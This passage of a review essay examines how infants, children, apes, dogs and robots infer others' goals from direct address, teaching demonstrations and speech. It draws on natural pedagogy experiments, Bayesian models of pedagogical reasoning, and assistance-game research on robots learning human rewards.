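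These numbers support a narrower conclusion than the one Király and colleagues draw. Of the 35 infants who were only looking on, 13 used the head touch, compared with none of the infants in Meltzoff's study who had never seen it. That is some evidence that onlookers learned the action, though Király and colleagues say there is none. Addressing the infants hardly changed how often they copied overall (15 of 34 against 13 of 35), but it did change whether they took the adult's hands into account. The most important comparison for the theory is when her hands were free, where 11 addressed infants copied the head touch against 5 onlookers. A gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

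Address alone was not enough to make most infants copy an action. In a second experiment with 45 infants, the adult always addressed them and had her hands free. When she stopped 2 cm short of the lamp and it stayed dark, 1 of 14 infants copied her. When the lamp lit up, 9 of 13 copied her a week later if she was in the room, and 9 of 18 did so with only a parent there. Infants seem to need a visible result before they treat a movement as a method, and many will use the method even when the adult is not there to see it.

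The infants also copied the head touch loosely. Of the 28 who copied it in the first experiment, only three began with the forehead. Ten used the mouth, others used a nose or cheek, and eight just brought their heads close. Every infant in that experiment had already lit the lamp by hand, which always worked, whereas about a third of those who tried with their heads failed to light it. Király and colleagues conclude that the infants had learned two goals, to light the lamp and to do it with the head. An onlooker would normally treat the head touch as a means that any easier movement could replace, but an infant who is being taught can see it as part of what they are supposed to achieve.

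If infants look for the point of a demonstration, they should also pay more attention to whatever they don't already know. Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra tested this in 2009 with 18-month-olds, who watched a toy animal hop or slide into a toy house. Infants copied the hopping or sliding more often when the adult had told them beforehand where the animal would end up than when they had been told nothing. Finding out about the house for themselves did not have this effect. The demonstration was the same each time, so what the adult had already told the infants changed what they took from it.

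### Rival explanations of the head touch

Other researchers explain the lamp results without appealing to teaching. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, got the usual result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were full. But they suspected that the strange sight of a woman clutching a blanket drew infants' attention away from her head. When they let infants get used to this sight first, 11 of 15 copied the head touch even though her hands were full. If infants had reasoned that she used her head only because her hands were full, getting used to the blanket should not have made more of them copy her.

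Király and colleagues reply that the blanket was just as distracting when the adult ignored the infants, yet those infants copied her no less often when her hands were full than when they were free. This is a fair argument that distraction isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't explain why familiarity with the blanket made such a difference.

Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that seeing a movement activates the infant's own version of it, provided the infant's posture is similar to the adult's and the movement has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the findings behind this proposal have other explanations. Infants' use of their mouths and noses to touch the lamp also counts against it, because an infant only reproducing the movement should have used its forehead.

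Several laboratories, but not all, have found that infants copy the head touch more often when the adult's hands are free than when they are full. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017), 10 of 20 infants aged 16 months copied it when the adult's hands were covered, and 4 of 10 did when they were visible. The groups were small and the infants a little older, so this is weak evidence against the effect. The finding that the effect depends on the adult addressing the infant is less secure still, because it comes mainly from one experiment with about 17 infants in each group.

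### Messages between strangers

Infants may also learn from communication that is not meant for them. Tauzin and Gergely showed 13-month-olds an animated figure that pushed a ball into view, exchanged three-note sequences with a second figure and hid the ball in one of two boxes. Later the first figure hid the ball again and left. The ball then jumped into the other box in front of the second figure. The first figure came back, exchanged sequences with the second again and went to one of the boxes.

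Half of the 40 infants heard exchanges in which each reply began with the note it answered and then varied. The other half heard the figures repeat the same three notes back and forth. A fully predictable reply carries no information, so the returning figure could have learned where its ball was only from the varied notes. After varied notes, infants looked for an average of 16.9 seconds when the figure went to the empty box and 10.9 seconds when it went to the ball, as if they expected the figure to know about the move. After identical notes, the averages were 12.3 and 16.8 seconds respectively, which was not a reliable difference.

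In the second experiment, with 40 new infants, the ball jumped out and then back into the same box. The figure had left the ball there, so infants should have expected the figure to look there whatever the notes meant, but they showed no expectation after either kind of exchange. Tauzin and Gergely suggest that the infants could not see what the figures had to talk about, and so became unsure whether the first figure still wanted its ball. In a third experiment, also with 40 infants, they removed the final exchange, and infants did expect the figure to look where the ball was. In one group, infants looked for 12.3 seconds when the figure visited the empty box and 8.0 seconds when it visited the ball. In the other group, they looked for 13.2 and 8.8 seconds.

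The explanation for the second experiment came after the result, though the third experiment did test one of its predictions. All three experiments were small and came from one laboratory. Infant research on what agents know has also had trouble with replication, as the ManyBabies project on toddlers' eye movements showed. If the finding holds, infants can use an exchange they don't understand to work out what somebody now believes. The exchange helps with beliefs, which are another of the unknowns in Alice's walk, rather than with what the figure wants, which the infants had already seen.

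### Whose liking is it?

Address can also make it harder to see what someone wants. A mother who tastes some mashed peas, catches her son's eye and beams may love peas, or she may be telling him that they are good to eat, whatever she thinks of them herself. *Social cognition* (Frith, 2008) gives the more extreme example of a mother who pretends to be afraid to keep her infant away from something dangerous. Her face shows what she wants the infant to do, but it is a poor guide to what she fears herself.

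Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, tested how 18-month-olds interpret an adult's display of feelings about objects. Infants whom the adult addressed took the display as information about the object and expected it to apply to other people, while infants who merely saw the display took it as that adult's own attitude.

*The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik in which an adult showed infants that she liked broccoli and disliked crackers, while the infants preferred crackers. When she later asked for food, 14-month-olds gave her crackers and 18-month-olds gave her broccoli. The older infants may have understood her taste, but they might instead have concluded that broccoli is the better food, or simply associated her with broccoli. To tell these readings apart, an experimenter has to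 have a second person ask for food, because an infant that had learned only about the first adult's taste would have no reason to give someone else broccoli.

Even younger infants can treat a preference as personal. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, 13-month-olds watched an actor repeatedly choose one object over another. The infants then expected that actor to choose an object of the same shape in a new colour, but had no expectation about what a different actor would choose. Frith, however, reports that 14-month-olds treat displays of emotion as facts about the object. Natural pedagogy could reconcile these findings if infants read a choice as personal and a display addressed to them as general. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the different results.

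Egyed and colleagues' result suggests that individual preferences are hard to learn from communication. An infant who hears "Mmm, peas!" from every adult in the family may learn that people eat peas without learning that its father hates them. Two children raised this way would agree that peas are for eating, even if neither could work out what a particular person wants.

### A special signal or a good way to get attention?

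Eye contact may work simply by making infants pay attention. The dispute over this has centred on gaze following, or looking where someone else looks. In 2008 Senju and Csibra reported that 6-month-olds followed a woman's gaze to an object if she had first looked at them or greeted them in baby talk. They did not follow it if a cartoon had appeared over her face instead, even though the cartoon also caught their attention.

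Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) argued in *Is ostension any more than attention?* that the cartoon was a poor comparison because it might have drawn attention away from the woman. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos in which an actor looked straight at the infant, shivered while looking down, nodded with or without eye contact, or did nothing special. The actor then turned towards one of two toys. Infants followed the turn after eye contact (p = 0.022) and after shivering (p = 0.027), but not when the actor had done nothing special. In that last condition, they had looked at the actor's head for about 1.2 seconds, against 1.5 in the others. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false".

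Later results have not settled the matter. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) describes further work by the group behind the shivering study, in which 6-month-olds followed gaze equally after eye contact, after shivering and after neither. Neither address nor a striking movement made a difference, which is hard for both sides to explain. However, a study in Vanuatu replicated Senju and Csibra's finding with infants aged 5 to 7 months, so the original result does not depend entirely on Western child-rearing.

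Ishikawa and colleagues also describe an experiment that measured heart rate in 10-month-olds. The infants followed an actor's gaze more often than chance only after eye contact, which also raised their heart rate. They looked at the actor's face for about the same time in every condition, so looking time cannot explain the difference. A higher heart rate predicted gaze following even without eye contact. This suggests that eye contact works partly by exciting infants. A defender of natural pedagogy could accept this explanation, but it does not require infants to expect a lesson.

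Gaze following is also only a small part of the theory. Infants may follow a shivering woman's gaze without expecting to learn anything general from her. Szufnarowska and colleagues' result therefore counts against the claim that infants need to be addressed before they follow gaze, but has less bearing on the claim that being addressed makes them expect general knowledge.

A failed replication is a more serious problem for that second claim. In 2008 Yoon, Johnson and Csibra reported that 9-month-olds tended to remember what an object looked like if an adult had pointed it out to them, and where it was if the adult had only reached for it. This fitted the theory well, because an object's appearance is a better guide to its kind than its position is. In 2019 Silverstein and colleagues tried twice to repeat the finding, the second time with changes they had discussed with one of the original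 team, and failed both times.

*The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) goes further and argues that the evidence for natural pedagogy is unsound. It notes, for instance, that infants do not consistently prefer direct gaze to averted gaze. It proposes instead that infants learn from teachers through ordinary reward learning, helped by a general inclination to be sociable.

The effects of address also seem to fade with age. Ishikawa and Itakura (2024), in *The development of social learning*, report that 20-month-olds follow gaze equally well with and without eye contact, and that 3-year-olds prefer to copy someone who uses tools in the conventional way, whether or not that person addresses them. They think that infants gradually learn that looking where others look is useful, and then no longer need to be addressed first. That is compatible with an innate sensitivity to address that matters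 most while infants know little, but also with a habit that infants learn from scratch.

There is reasonable evidence that direct address affects what infants look at and copy. The evidence that it does so by making them expect general knowledge is much weaker. That evidence now comes largely from studies such as Egyed and colleagues', which other laboratories would need to repeat.

### Pointing for apes and dogs

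Someone who reaches for a cup probably wants it, but someone who looks at you and points to the cup probably wants you to know something about it. To make use of the gesture, you have to assume that they are trying to help. Apes are good at recognizing simple goals but find it surprisingly hard to interpret pointing in this way.

In the usual test, an experimenter hides food under one of two containers and points to the right one. In 2002 Hare and colleagues reported that dogs were better than chimpanzees at using such signals, and that even puppies with little experience of people did well. Hare and Tomasello then found in 2004 that chimpanzees did better when a competitor reached towards the right container than when a helpful person pointed to it. The two gestures look much alike. A chimpanzee that sees someone trying to get at a container can infer that it holds food, but to follow a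 pointing gesture it must also expect somebody to tell it where food is. Tomasello thinks that chimpanzees lack this expectation.

Apes address one another with gestures. Graham, Rossano and Moore (2024), in *The origin of great ape gestural forms*, describe many of these as acts of showing, such as presenting a shoulder for grooming or reaching up towards another ape before climbing onto it. They are mostly requests for the other ape to do something. *Inferential Communication* distinguishes such requests from fully ostensive communication, in which the signaller also wants its partner to realise that it is being told something. An ape used to requests may have little reason to think that a pointing human is offering it information.

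Dogs resemble infants in some ways. In 2012 Kaminski, Schulz and Tomasello found that dogs relied on eye contact, and to a lesser extent on hearing their name, to decide whether a gesture was meant for them. But the dogs seemed not to use gestures directed at another person, whereas Tauzin and Gergely's infants apparently learned from an exchange between two strangers. Kaminski and colleagues suggest that dogs may take pointing as an order to go somewhere. A dog could find food by obeying such an order without understanding that anyone had told it where the food was.

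The comparison between the species may also be unfair to apes. In a 2019 review of pointing experiments, Clark, Elsherif and Leavens noted that experimenters usually test apes through bars or mesh and dogs with no barrier. Most of the dogs were also pets, while many of the apes had grown up with other apes, and apes raised by people tend to follow points better. The apes' poor results may be partly due to their upbringing and the way researchers test them.

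## What does a demonstration meant to teach reveal that ordinary action does not?

An observer can learn from direct address that someone is teaching, but still has to work out what the lesson is. A good teacher makes this easier by choosing actions for what the observer will learn from them. In ordinary action, people reveal their goals only as a by-product of pursuing them.

### How a teacher chooses what to show

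Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with two rules that depend on each other:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is the truth that the teacher wants to get across, such as a goal, and d is what she shows, such as an action. Under the first rule, she picks an action more often the more strongly it would make the learner believe the truth. The number α sets how strongly she favours convincing actions. At 0 she picks at random from the actions that fit the truth, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the most convincing one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The second rule is the inverse planning rule, except that the learner considers how likely a teacher would be to choose this action instead of how likely someone would be to take it for its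 own sake.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk past a lawn and tries to learn whether the grass is off limits. Suppose two goals are equally likely. Under G1, the walker wants to cross the park and doesn't mind the grass, so the pavement (x) and the grass (y) are equally good. Under G2, she wants to keep off the grass, so only the pavement will do. She takes the pavement.

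1. An ordinary walker with goal G1 takes the pavement half the time, and one with goal G2 always takes it. An observer of ordinary action therefore gives G1 a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. If she had walked on the grass, G1 would have been certain.
2. A teacher with goal G1 compares what each route would tell this observer. The pavement would leave the observer's belief in G1 at 1/3, and the grass would raise it to 1. Choosing in proportion to these numbers, she takes the pavement 1/4 of the time and the grass 3/4 of the time. A teacher with goal G2 always takes the pavement.
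3. A learner who knows that she is teaching uses these new figures and gives G1 a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20.

A learner who watches someone avoid the grass is more confident that it is off limits if they expect a lesson, even though the walk is the same either way. A teacher would probably have stepped on the grass if it were fine, so the learner can treat what the teacher didn't do as evidence.

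If the reasoning continues, a teacher with goal G1 who knows that the learner allows for her teaching would take the pavement only 1/6 of the time, and a learner who knew this would give G1 a probability of 1/7. Shafto and colleagues look for the point at which further rounds change nothing. In this example the learner's probability for G1 falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/7 and so on towards 0, so in the end the learner takes a walk on the pavement to mean "keep off the grass". They claim only that the result describes what people infer, not that people go through all these rounds in their heads.

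If the walker was not teaching, the learner in step 3 is too confident that the walker minds the grass. Of every 100 ordinary walkers who take the pavement, about 33 don't mind the grass, but the learner expects only 20.

People seem to choose and interpret examples roughly in this way. Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to mark points on a screen that would help someone else guess the position of a rectangle. When the students had two points to place, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners and 97% of those outside were close to its edge, after adjusting for area. Other students had to guess the rectangle. If they believed a teacher had chosen two points inside it, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not.

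That comparison is imperfect because the two groups got their points in different ways. In a second experiment that solved this problem, 84 people each saw three lines of various lengths as examples of a "widget". Earlier participants had picked some of these sets for teaching, and the rest were random. The experimenters told some people the truth about where their lines came from and others the opposite. People who believed that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of new lengths as widgets, whether or not a teacher had.

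### Showing and doing

People also move differently when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 59 people moved around a grid with three marked squares, one of which held a reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching the reward, while others, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the three squares, some routes made it clear early on which square the player was heading for. The teachers took such a route on 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did so even though reaching the square would have revealed their goal anyway.

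In a second experiment, with 58 people, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which made eight possible combinations. The players knew which colours were safe. Those who were simply doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those who were demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. The demonstrators returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, and a watcher could infer from this walking back and forth over a colour that it was safe.

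Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, then played recordings of these routes to new observers, who had to say which colours were safe. Watching a player who was demonstrating multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while knowing that the player was trying to communicate multiplied them by only 1.14. Another experiment used green tiles that could carry a player over the next square. "Strong" tiles did this three times in four and "weak" ones once in four, and 320 observers had to say which kind they were seeing. Watching a player who was demonstrating more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, and knowing the player's intention made no difference. Most of the benefit of teaching therefore came from what the teachers did, and observers could benefit without realising that anyone was teaching them.

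The green tiles also show that a demonstration can narrow down the possible goals very efficiently, but relies on a normative assumption that the observer already holds. Players who were showing took more jumps that could land them on a red square, where they would lose ten points. Such a jump tells the observer that the player expects the tile to work, but only if the observer assumes that people try not to lose points. An observer who thought that players wanted to lose points would take the same jump as a sign that the tile was weak.

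### What a teacher leaves out

If Alice shows a house guest how to make her coffee and adds no sugar, he can conclude that she doesn't want any, but if he only sees her drinking it without sugar, she may just have run out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* that children draw the same kind of conclusion from what a teacher omits.

In one experiment, 85 preschoolers, on average just under five years old, received a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection, though none of this was obvious from looking at it. For some children, an adult said she would show them how her toy worked, then pulled a tube to make it squeak. For others, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third version she made the toy squeak as if by accident, and in a fourth she only held it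 up. She then left the children to play.

| What the adult did | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 seconds | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 seconds | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Squeaked the toy "by accident" | 133 seconds | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Only held up the toy | 206 seconds | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Children who had received a complete lesson explored and discovered less. They seem to have reasoned that a helpful adult who knew about the music and the light would have shown them. The interrupted lesson contained the same words, eye contact and squeak, but the children who saw it explored more, presumably because the adult might have had more to show them. Direct address alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

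In a second experiment, 64 children either heard the lesson directly, overheard the adult giving it to another child or to their own parent, or saw her squeak the toy for her own enjoyment. Those who overheard another child's lesson found 0.75 of the toy's other functions on average, not many more than those who heard it directly (0.50). Those who overheard a lesson to their parent found 1.31, and those who saw the adult enjoying herself found 1.00. These results make sense if children assume that teachers suit a lesson to what the pupil already knows, and that other children know about as much as they do. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have paid less attention to a lesson for a parent, although they learned the squeak equally well from it.

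The children reasoned sensibly but got the wrong answer, because the adult knew about three other functions and didn't mention them. Real teachers also leave things out when they are in a hurry or don't know everything. A pupil who treats silence as evidence will then make the same mistake as the overconfident learner in the park.

However, teaching does not always make children explore less. *Communication in Action* describes an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult put a block on some paperclips and the clips stuck to it. The children then got similar blocks that did not attract anything. Four-year-olds tried more times to pick up clips with these blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if she had dropped her block on the clips by accident or placed it there without engaging the children. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. In both studies, teaching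 seems to have focused children's efforts on what the adult had shown them.

### Showing and telling

A demonstration consists of particular actions, and a learner has to guess the general rule behind them, whereas words can state it. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a game for pairs. The learner collected objects that were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Only the teacher could see which objects gained or lost points. Some teachers typed messages between rounds, while others played the level as the learner watched.

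In the first experiment, completed by 208 pairs, learners knew more about the rule at the end if their teachers had used words. The advantage was larger for complicated rules. One teacher could write that the good objects were "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", which is hard to convey by picking things up. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045).

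In the second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, some teachers could see where the good objects were but not their colour, shape or fill. Teaching by message became much less effective, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. One teacher resorted to typing out the value of every object in every round. An earlier study, *Show or Tell?*, similarly found that demonstrations suffered less when teacher and learner saw different things, but conveyed less nuance.

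The comparison may be a little unfair to demonstration. In the second experiment, 1,078 of the 1,430 demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers played much as they would have for themselves. Perhaps the players who looped over coloured tiles would have taught more. The messages also went only one way, so learners could not ask questions. The study did not cover physical skills such as dancing, where demonstration is common.

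The results fit the limit that apes and infants reached with goals beyond the immediate situation. Even in a demonstration, Alice would pick the same dishes whether she objects to killing animals or just dislikes the taste of meat. She could make her reason clear in a sentence if her listener shares the concepts she uses.

### Teaching a machine

Most methods for learning a reward function from behaviour assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the task as a game, now called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. The reward can depend on the actions of both.

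The robot and the person share the same reward, so both benefit when the robot learns what she wants. In a simple version, she first gives a demonstration and the robot then acts alone. The robot's best strategy is to work out how probable each reward function is, given what she did, and take the actions with the highest average reward under those probabilities. Her best strategy may be to give a demonstration that earns less reward but teaches the robot more.

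*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) builds the recursive reasoning of Shafto and colleagues into this game. Its solution is an equilibrium in which the person's way of teaching and the robot's way of learning suit each other. The paper also replaces the usual assumption that the person is perfectly rational with a model drawn from research on human thinking.

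One difficulty with their approach is that there may be more than one equilibrium. Tapping a mug could mean "use this one" or "leave this one alone", and either code works as long as both players use the same one. Another is that the calculations become unmanageable as the task grows. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies of assistance games used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, in small grids with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons.

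Recent work has focused on solving larger or faster games. *AssistanceZero* presents a scalable method that makes the simplifying assumption that the person's actions depend only on the current situation and her goal. Earlier results show that at least one of her best strategies has this form. But a human teacher often remembers what she has already tried and changes her approach when a pupil still looks puzzled.

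*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents a planning method for robots that have to decide on the spot. The method plans only a short way ahead and stops the recursive reasoning ("she knows that I know") early. This gives an exact solution when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, as when someone walks across the grass and so shows at once that they don't mind it.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly and must learn to cooperate. In the long run, its efficient algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have achieved in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result is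 relevant to the problem of the mugs because it shows that two players who start without a shared code can learn to work together. But the paper specifies an algorithm for the person as well as for the assistant, and real people may not follow it.

### Expecting a lesson from someone who isn't teaching

Even with a faster algorithm, a robot still has to work out whether the person in front of it is teaching. Suppose the robot in the park has to carry a parcel to the other side. Crossing the lawn saves three minutes if walking on the grass is allowed. If it is not, the damage makes crossing as bad as a one-minute delay. On average, crossing is worthwhile if the chance that it is allowed is above 1/4.

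After seeing the woman take the pavement, a robot that assumes ordinary action puts this chance at 1/3 and crosses. A robot that assumes a lesson puts it at 0.20 and goes round. Both cross if they saw her on the grass. With these invented numbers, the robot saves the following number of minutes on average:

| | She was teaching | She was not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes that she was teaching | 1.125 | 0.75 |
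| Robot assumes that she was not | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings of person and robot rank in the same order in every game where the two players share a payoff. A teacher does best with a robot that expects teaching, because that robot's strategy is by definition the best reply to hers. With a robot that takes actions at face value, a teacher does at least as well as an ordinary person, because she has adapted her actions to that robot. An ordinary person does at least as well with the face-value robot as with the one that expects teaching, because the face-value robot's strategy is the best reply to ordinary action. So a robot that takes a teacher's actions at face value always does at least as well as one that expects teaching from an ordinary person.

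This is less decisive than it sounds, because the proof compares the results of the two mistakes, not how much each loses relative to reading the person correctly. In the table, wrongly assuming that someone is teaching loses 0.25 minutes, and failing to recognize that they are teaching loses 0.125. If the shortcut saved only 2.2 minutes, the losses would be 0.05 and 0.225. A robot that mostly meets teachers could then do better by assuming that people are teaching. Even with the numbers in the table, it should assume this if more than two thirds of the people it meets are teaching.

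Evidence from real people is less favourable to the robot that expects a lesson. Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the routes people took in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile game. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with ordinary players than the face-value robot did with teachers. But it also did slightly worse than the face-value robot when players were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

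Part of the reason may be that people who try to teach don't always do it as the model predicts. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the teaching model better than the model of ordinary action. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that interpreted actions as teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the accuracy of the robot that took actions at face value hardly changed. At 90%, the first robot would still have been more accurate, so the real players must have departed from the model in other ways too.

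A robot could allow for both possibilities. If it thought the woman in the park was 70% likely to be teaching, it would give G1 a probability of about 0.25 after seeing her on the pavement, between the 0.33 for ordinary action and the 0.20 for a lesson. The way people move might also help. In *Communication in Action*, a model that was unsure whether players were communicating assigned a higher probability of communication to those who were showing. But when Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixture of the two models, it did no better at inferring the reward function, even though the mixture was much better at predicting what the would-be teachers did.

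Their small example of how this can happen is easier to follow with drinks. Three people want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers go to a tea house and one goes to a café that sells both drinks. Two of the coffee drinkers go to the same café and four go to a coffee bar. One model gets all these proportions right. Another gets them right except that it gives coffee drinkers a two-thirds chance of going to the café, instead of one third. The nine choices are four times as probable under the first model as under the second.

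An observer who thinks that tea and coffee are equally popular has to guess what the three people in the café want. The accurate model gives even odds for each of them. The inaccurate one gives coffee a probability of two thirds, which is closer to the truth, since two of the three want coffee. It gives the nine people's true wants a probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the accurate model. The inaccurate model does better because its mistake happens to offset the observer's underestimate of how many people want coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that perfect prediction can leave a person's wants undetermined. This example shows that improving a prediction can also make a guess about those wants worse.

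Milli and Dragan suggest that simple robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. Ho and colleagues' 2016 results support this, because a standard algorithm that knew nothing about teaching learned the value of the tiles better from showing than from doing. But limits on what the learners could conclude may have prevented an obvious mistake. Ho and colleagues did not let the algorithm give any coloured tile a positive value, and Milli and Dragan's robots could only choose between safe and dangerous. Without such limits, a robot that took actions at face value might have seen someone loop over the orange tiles and concluded that she valued them.

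## How far do words settle which goal an action serves?

The player who looped over the orange tiles could have prevented this mistake by saying "orange is safe". When an action has several possible explanations, a few words can pick out one of them, even before the action has gone far enough to show anything. But people may not usually rely on words, since watching may be enough and often nobody says anything.

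### "There!" and "Woops!"

Infants respond to what adults say about their own actions well before they can say much themselves. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult showed 20 infants a series of two-step actions that made toys do something interesting. The adult said "There!" with some actions, as if they were deliberate, and "Woops!" with others, as if they were accidental. When given a turn, the infants copied almost twice as many "There!" actions as "Woops!" actions.

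The infants may have relied on tone of voice rather than words. Even younger infants can use tone, according to *Twelve-month-olds understand social intentions based on prosody and gesture shape* (Esteve-Gibert, Prieto and Liszkowski, 2017), a study of how infants interpret a caregiver's voice and hand shape when the caregiver draws their attention to an object. Either way, infants seem to treat the voice as evidence of whether someone meant to do something. The evidence that apes distinguish deliberate from accidental actions is weak.

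Infants also seem to expect other people to learn about a speaker's goal from speech, even when the infants themselves don't understand the words. In *Twelve-month-old infants recognize that speech can communicate unobservable intentions*, Vouloumanos, Onishi and Pogue (2012) showed 48 infants a woman, on her own, trying to put a ring on a funnel that was just out of reach. A second person, who had not seen this, then joined her. The woman, who by now could not reach any of the objects, turned to the newcomer and either said "koba", a made-up word, or coughed. The newcomer then either put the ring on the funnel, tried and failed to do so, or took another ring off the funnel and stacked it on the one on the floor.

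After "koba", infants looked longer at the failed attempt and at the wrong stacking than at the successful one, as if they expected the newcomer to know what the woman wanted. After the cough, they looked at all three for about the same time.

Infants apparently took "koba" to be about the speaker's own goal, rather than a message to the newcomer about what funnels are for in general. To test this, the team showed 16 more infants a version in which a man had tried to stack the ring and a woman then said "koba". These infants looked longer when the newcomer stacked the ring than infants had when the speaker was the one who had tried to stack it. This doesn't contradict natural pedagogy, because nobody was addressing the infants.

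Each version of the experiment had only eight infants. The infants also learned nothing about the goal from "koba", because they had already watched the woman try to reach the funnel. The experiment is evidence that infants know speech can convey a goal, but it doesn't show that they can learn a goal from speech. Vouloumanos, Martin and Onishi (2014) report that even 6-month-olds, who understand a few words at most, have some idea that speech communicates.

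### One necklace, two lessons

With older children, experimenters can keep the action the same and change only the sentence that introduces it. In Clegg's *The Art of Convention* (2013), a researcher made a necklace in front of 125 children aged 3 to 6. She added useless steps, such as stretching out the string twice and touching each bead to her forehead. She told some children, "I am going to make a necklace," and others, "Everyone always does it this way." The children then got their own string and beads.

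The children who had heard that everyone did it this way copied her more closely than those who had heard that she was making a necklace. Their average scores were 2.23 and 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 5. The first group was more likely to stretch the string and to touch the beads to their foreheads. None of the 28 children who got the materials without a demonstration did either. When the children later taught a puppet, the averages were 2.09 and 1.36.

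Clegg argues that the two groups of children differed in how they interpreted the demonstration, not in how well they remembered it. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they recalled which string and beads the researcher had used (p = 0.09). However, the recall averages in the thesis are identical to those for another measure, which looks like a copying error, so this evidence is shaky.

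Touching a bead to your forehead doesn't help you make a necklace, but it may be the whole point if the goal is to do what everyone does. Király and colleagues drew a similar distinction for infants who lit a lamp with their heads, but they inferred it from what the infants copied, whereas here a single sentence seems to have produced it. The children may instead have taken "Everyone always does it this way" as an instruction to copy, in which case they need not have changed their minds about the researcher's goal. One of the two sentences also names a goal while the other mentions a custom, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

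*A cross-cultural comparison of children's imitative flexibility* (Clegg) reports that children in both the United States and Vanuatu copied more closely when a task looked like a custom than when it looked like a means to an end. *Parents scaffold flexible imitation during early childhood* (Clegg and Legare, 2016) describes an experiment with 69 pairs of parents and children, in which the wording also influenced the children through what their parents did.

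A visible result can also show children what an action is for, so words are most useful when there isn't one. UT Austin's *Selective Imitation Shows Children are Flexible Social Learners, Study Finds* (2015) describes two videos in which an experimenter carried out the same kind of arbitrary sequence with some objects and a box. In one, the objects ended up where they had started. In the other, the experimenter used the last object to open the box and then put it inside. Children copied more closely when nothing had changed by the end. According to Neuroscience News' *Selective Imitation Makes For Precocious Social Learners*, this experiment involved 57 children, and a second one with 211 children produced a similar difference by changing the wording.

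### A request for the blue door

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, measured how much words add for an adult who can also see what is going on. They used animations of a person and a robot working together in a maze. The pair wanted one of four coloured gems, which only the person could pick up. Some gems were behind locked doors that each needed a key of the same colour, and the two could pass keys to each other.

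The researchers recruited 120 people and showed each of them 10 of the 20 animations. Half the participants also saw what the person said to the robot at the start, such as "Pass me the blue key." At four or five points in each animation, participants ticked every gem they thought was likely to be the goal. They earned a bonus for accurate answers.

In one maze, the person could walk straight to the green gem, but the other three gems and the robot were behind a red door and a blue door. The person asked, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Someone who wanted the green gem would not need a door unlocked, and someone who wanted the red gem would have asked for the red door, which was closer to it. The request therefore left the yellow and blue gems as possible goals, and only the person's later movements showed which one the team was after.

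Ying and colleagues' model of this reasoning is the inverse planning rule with one more term:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal)

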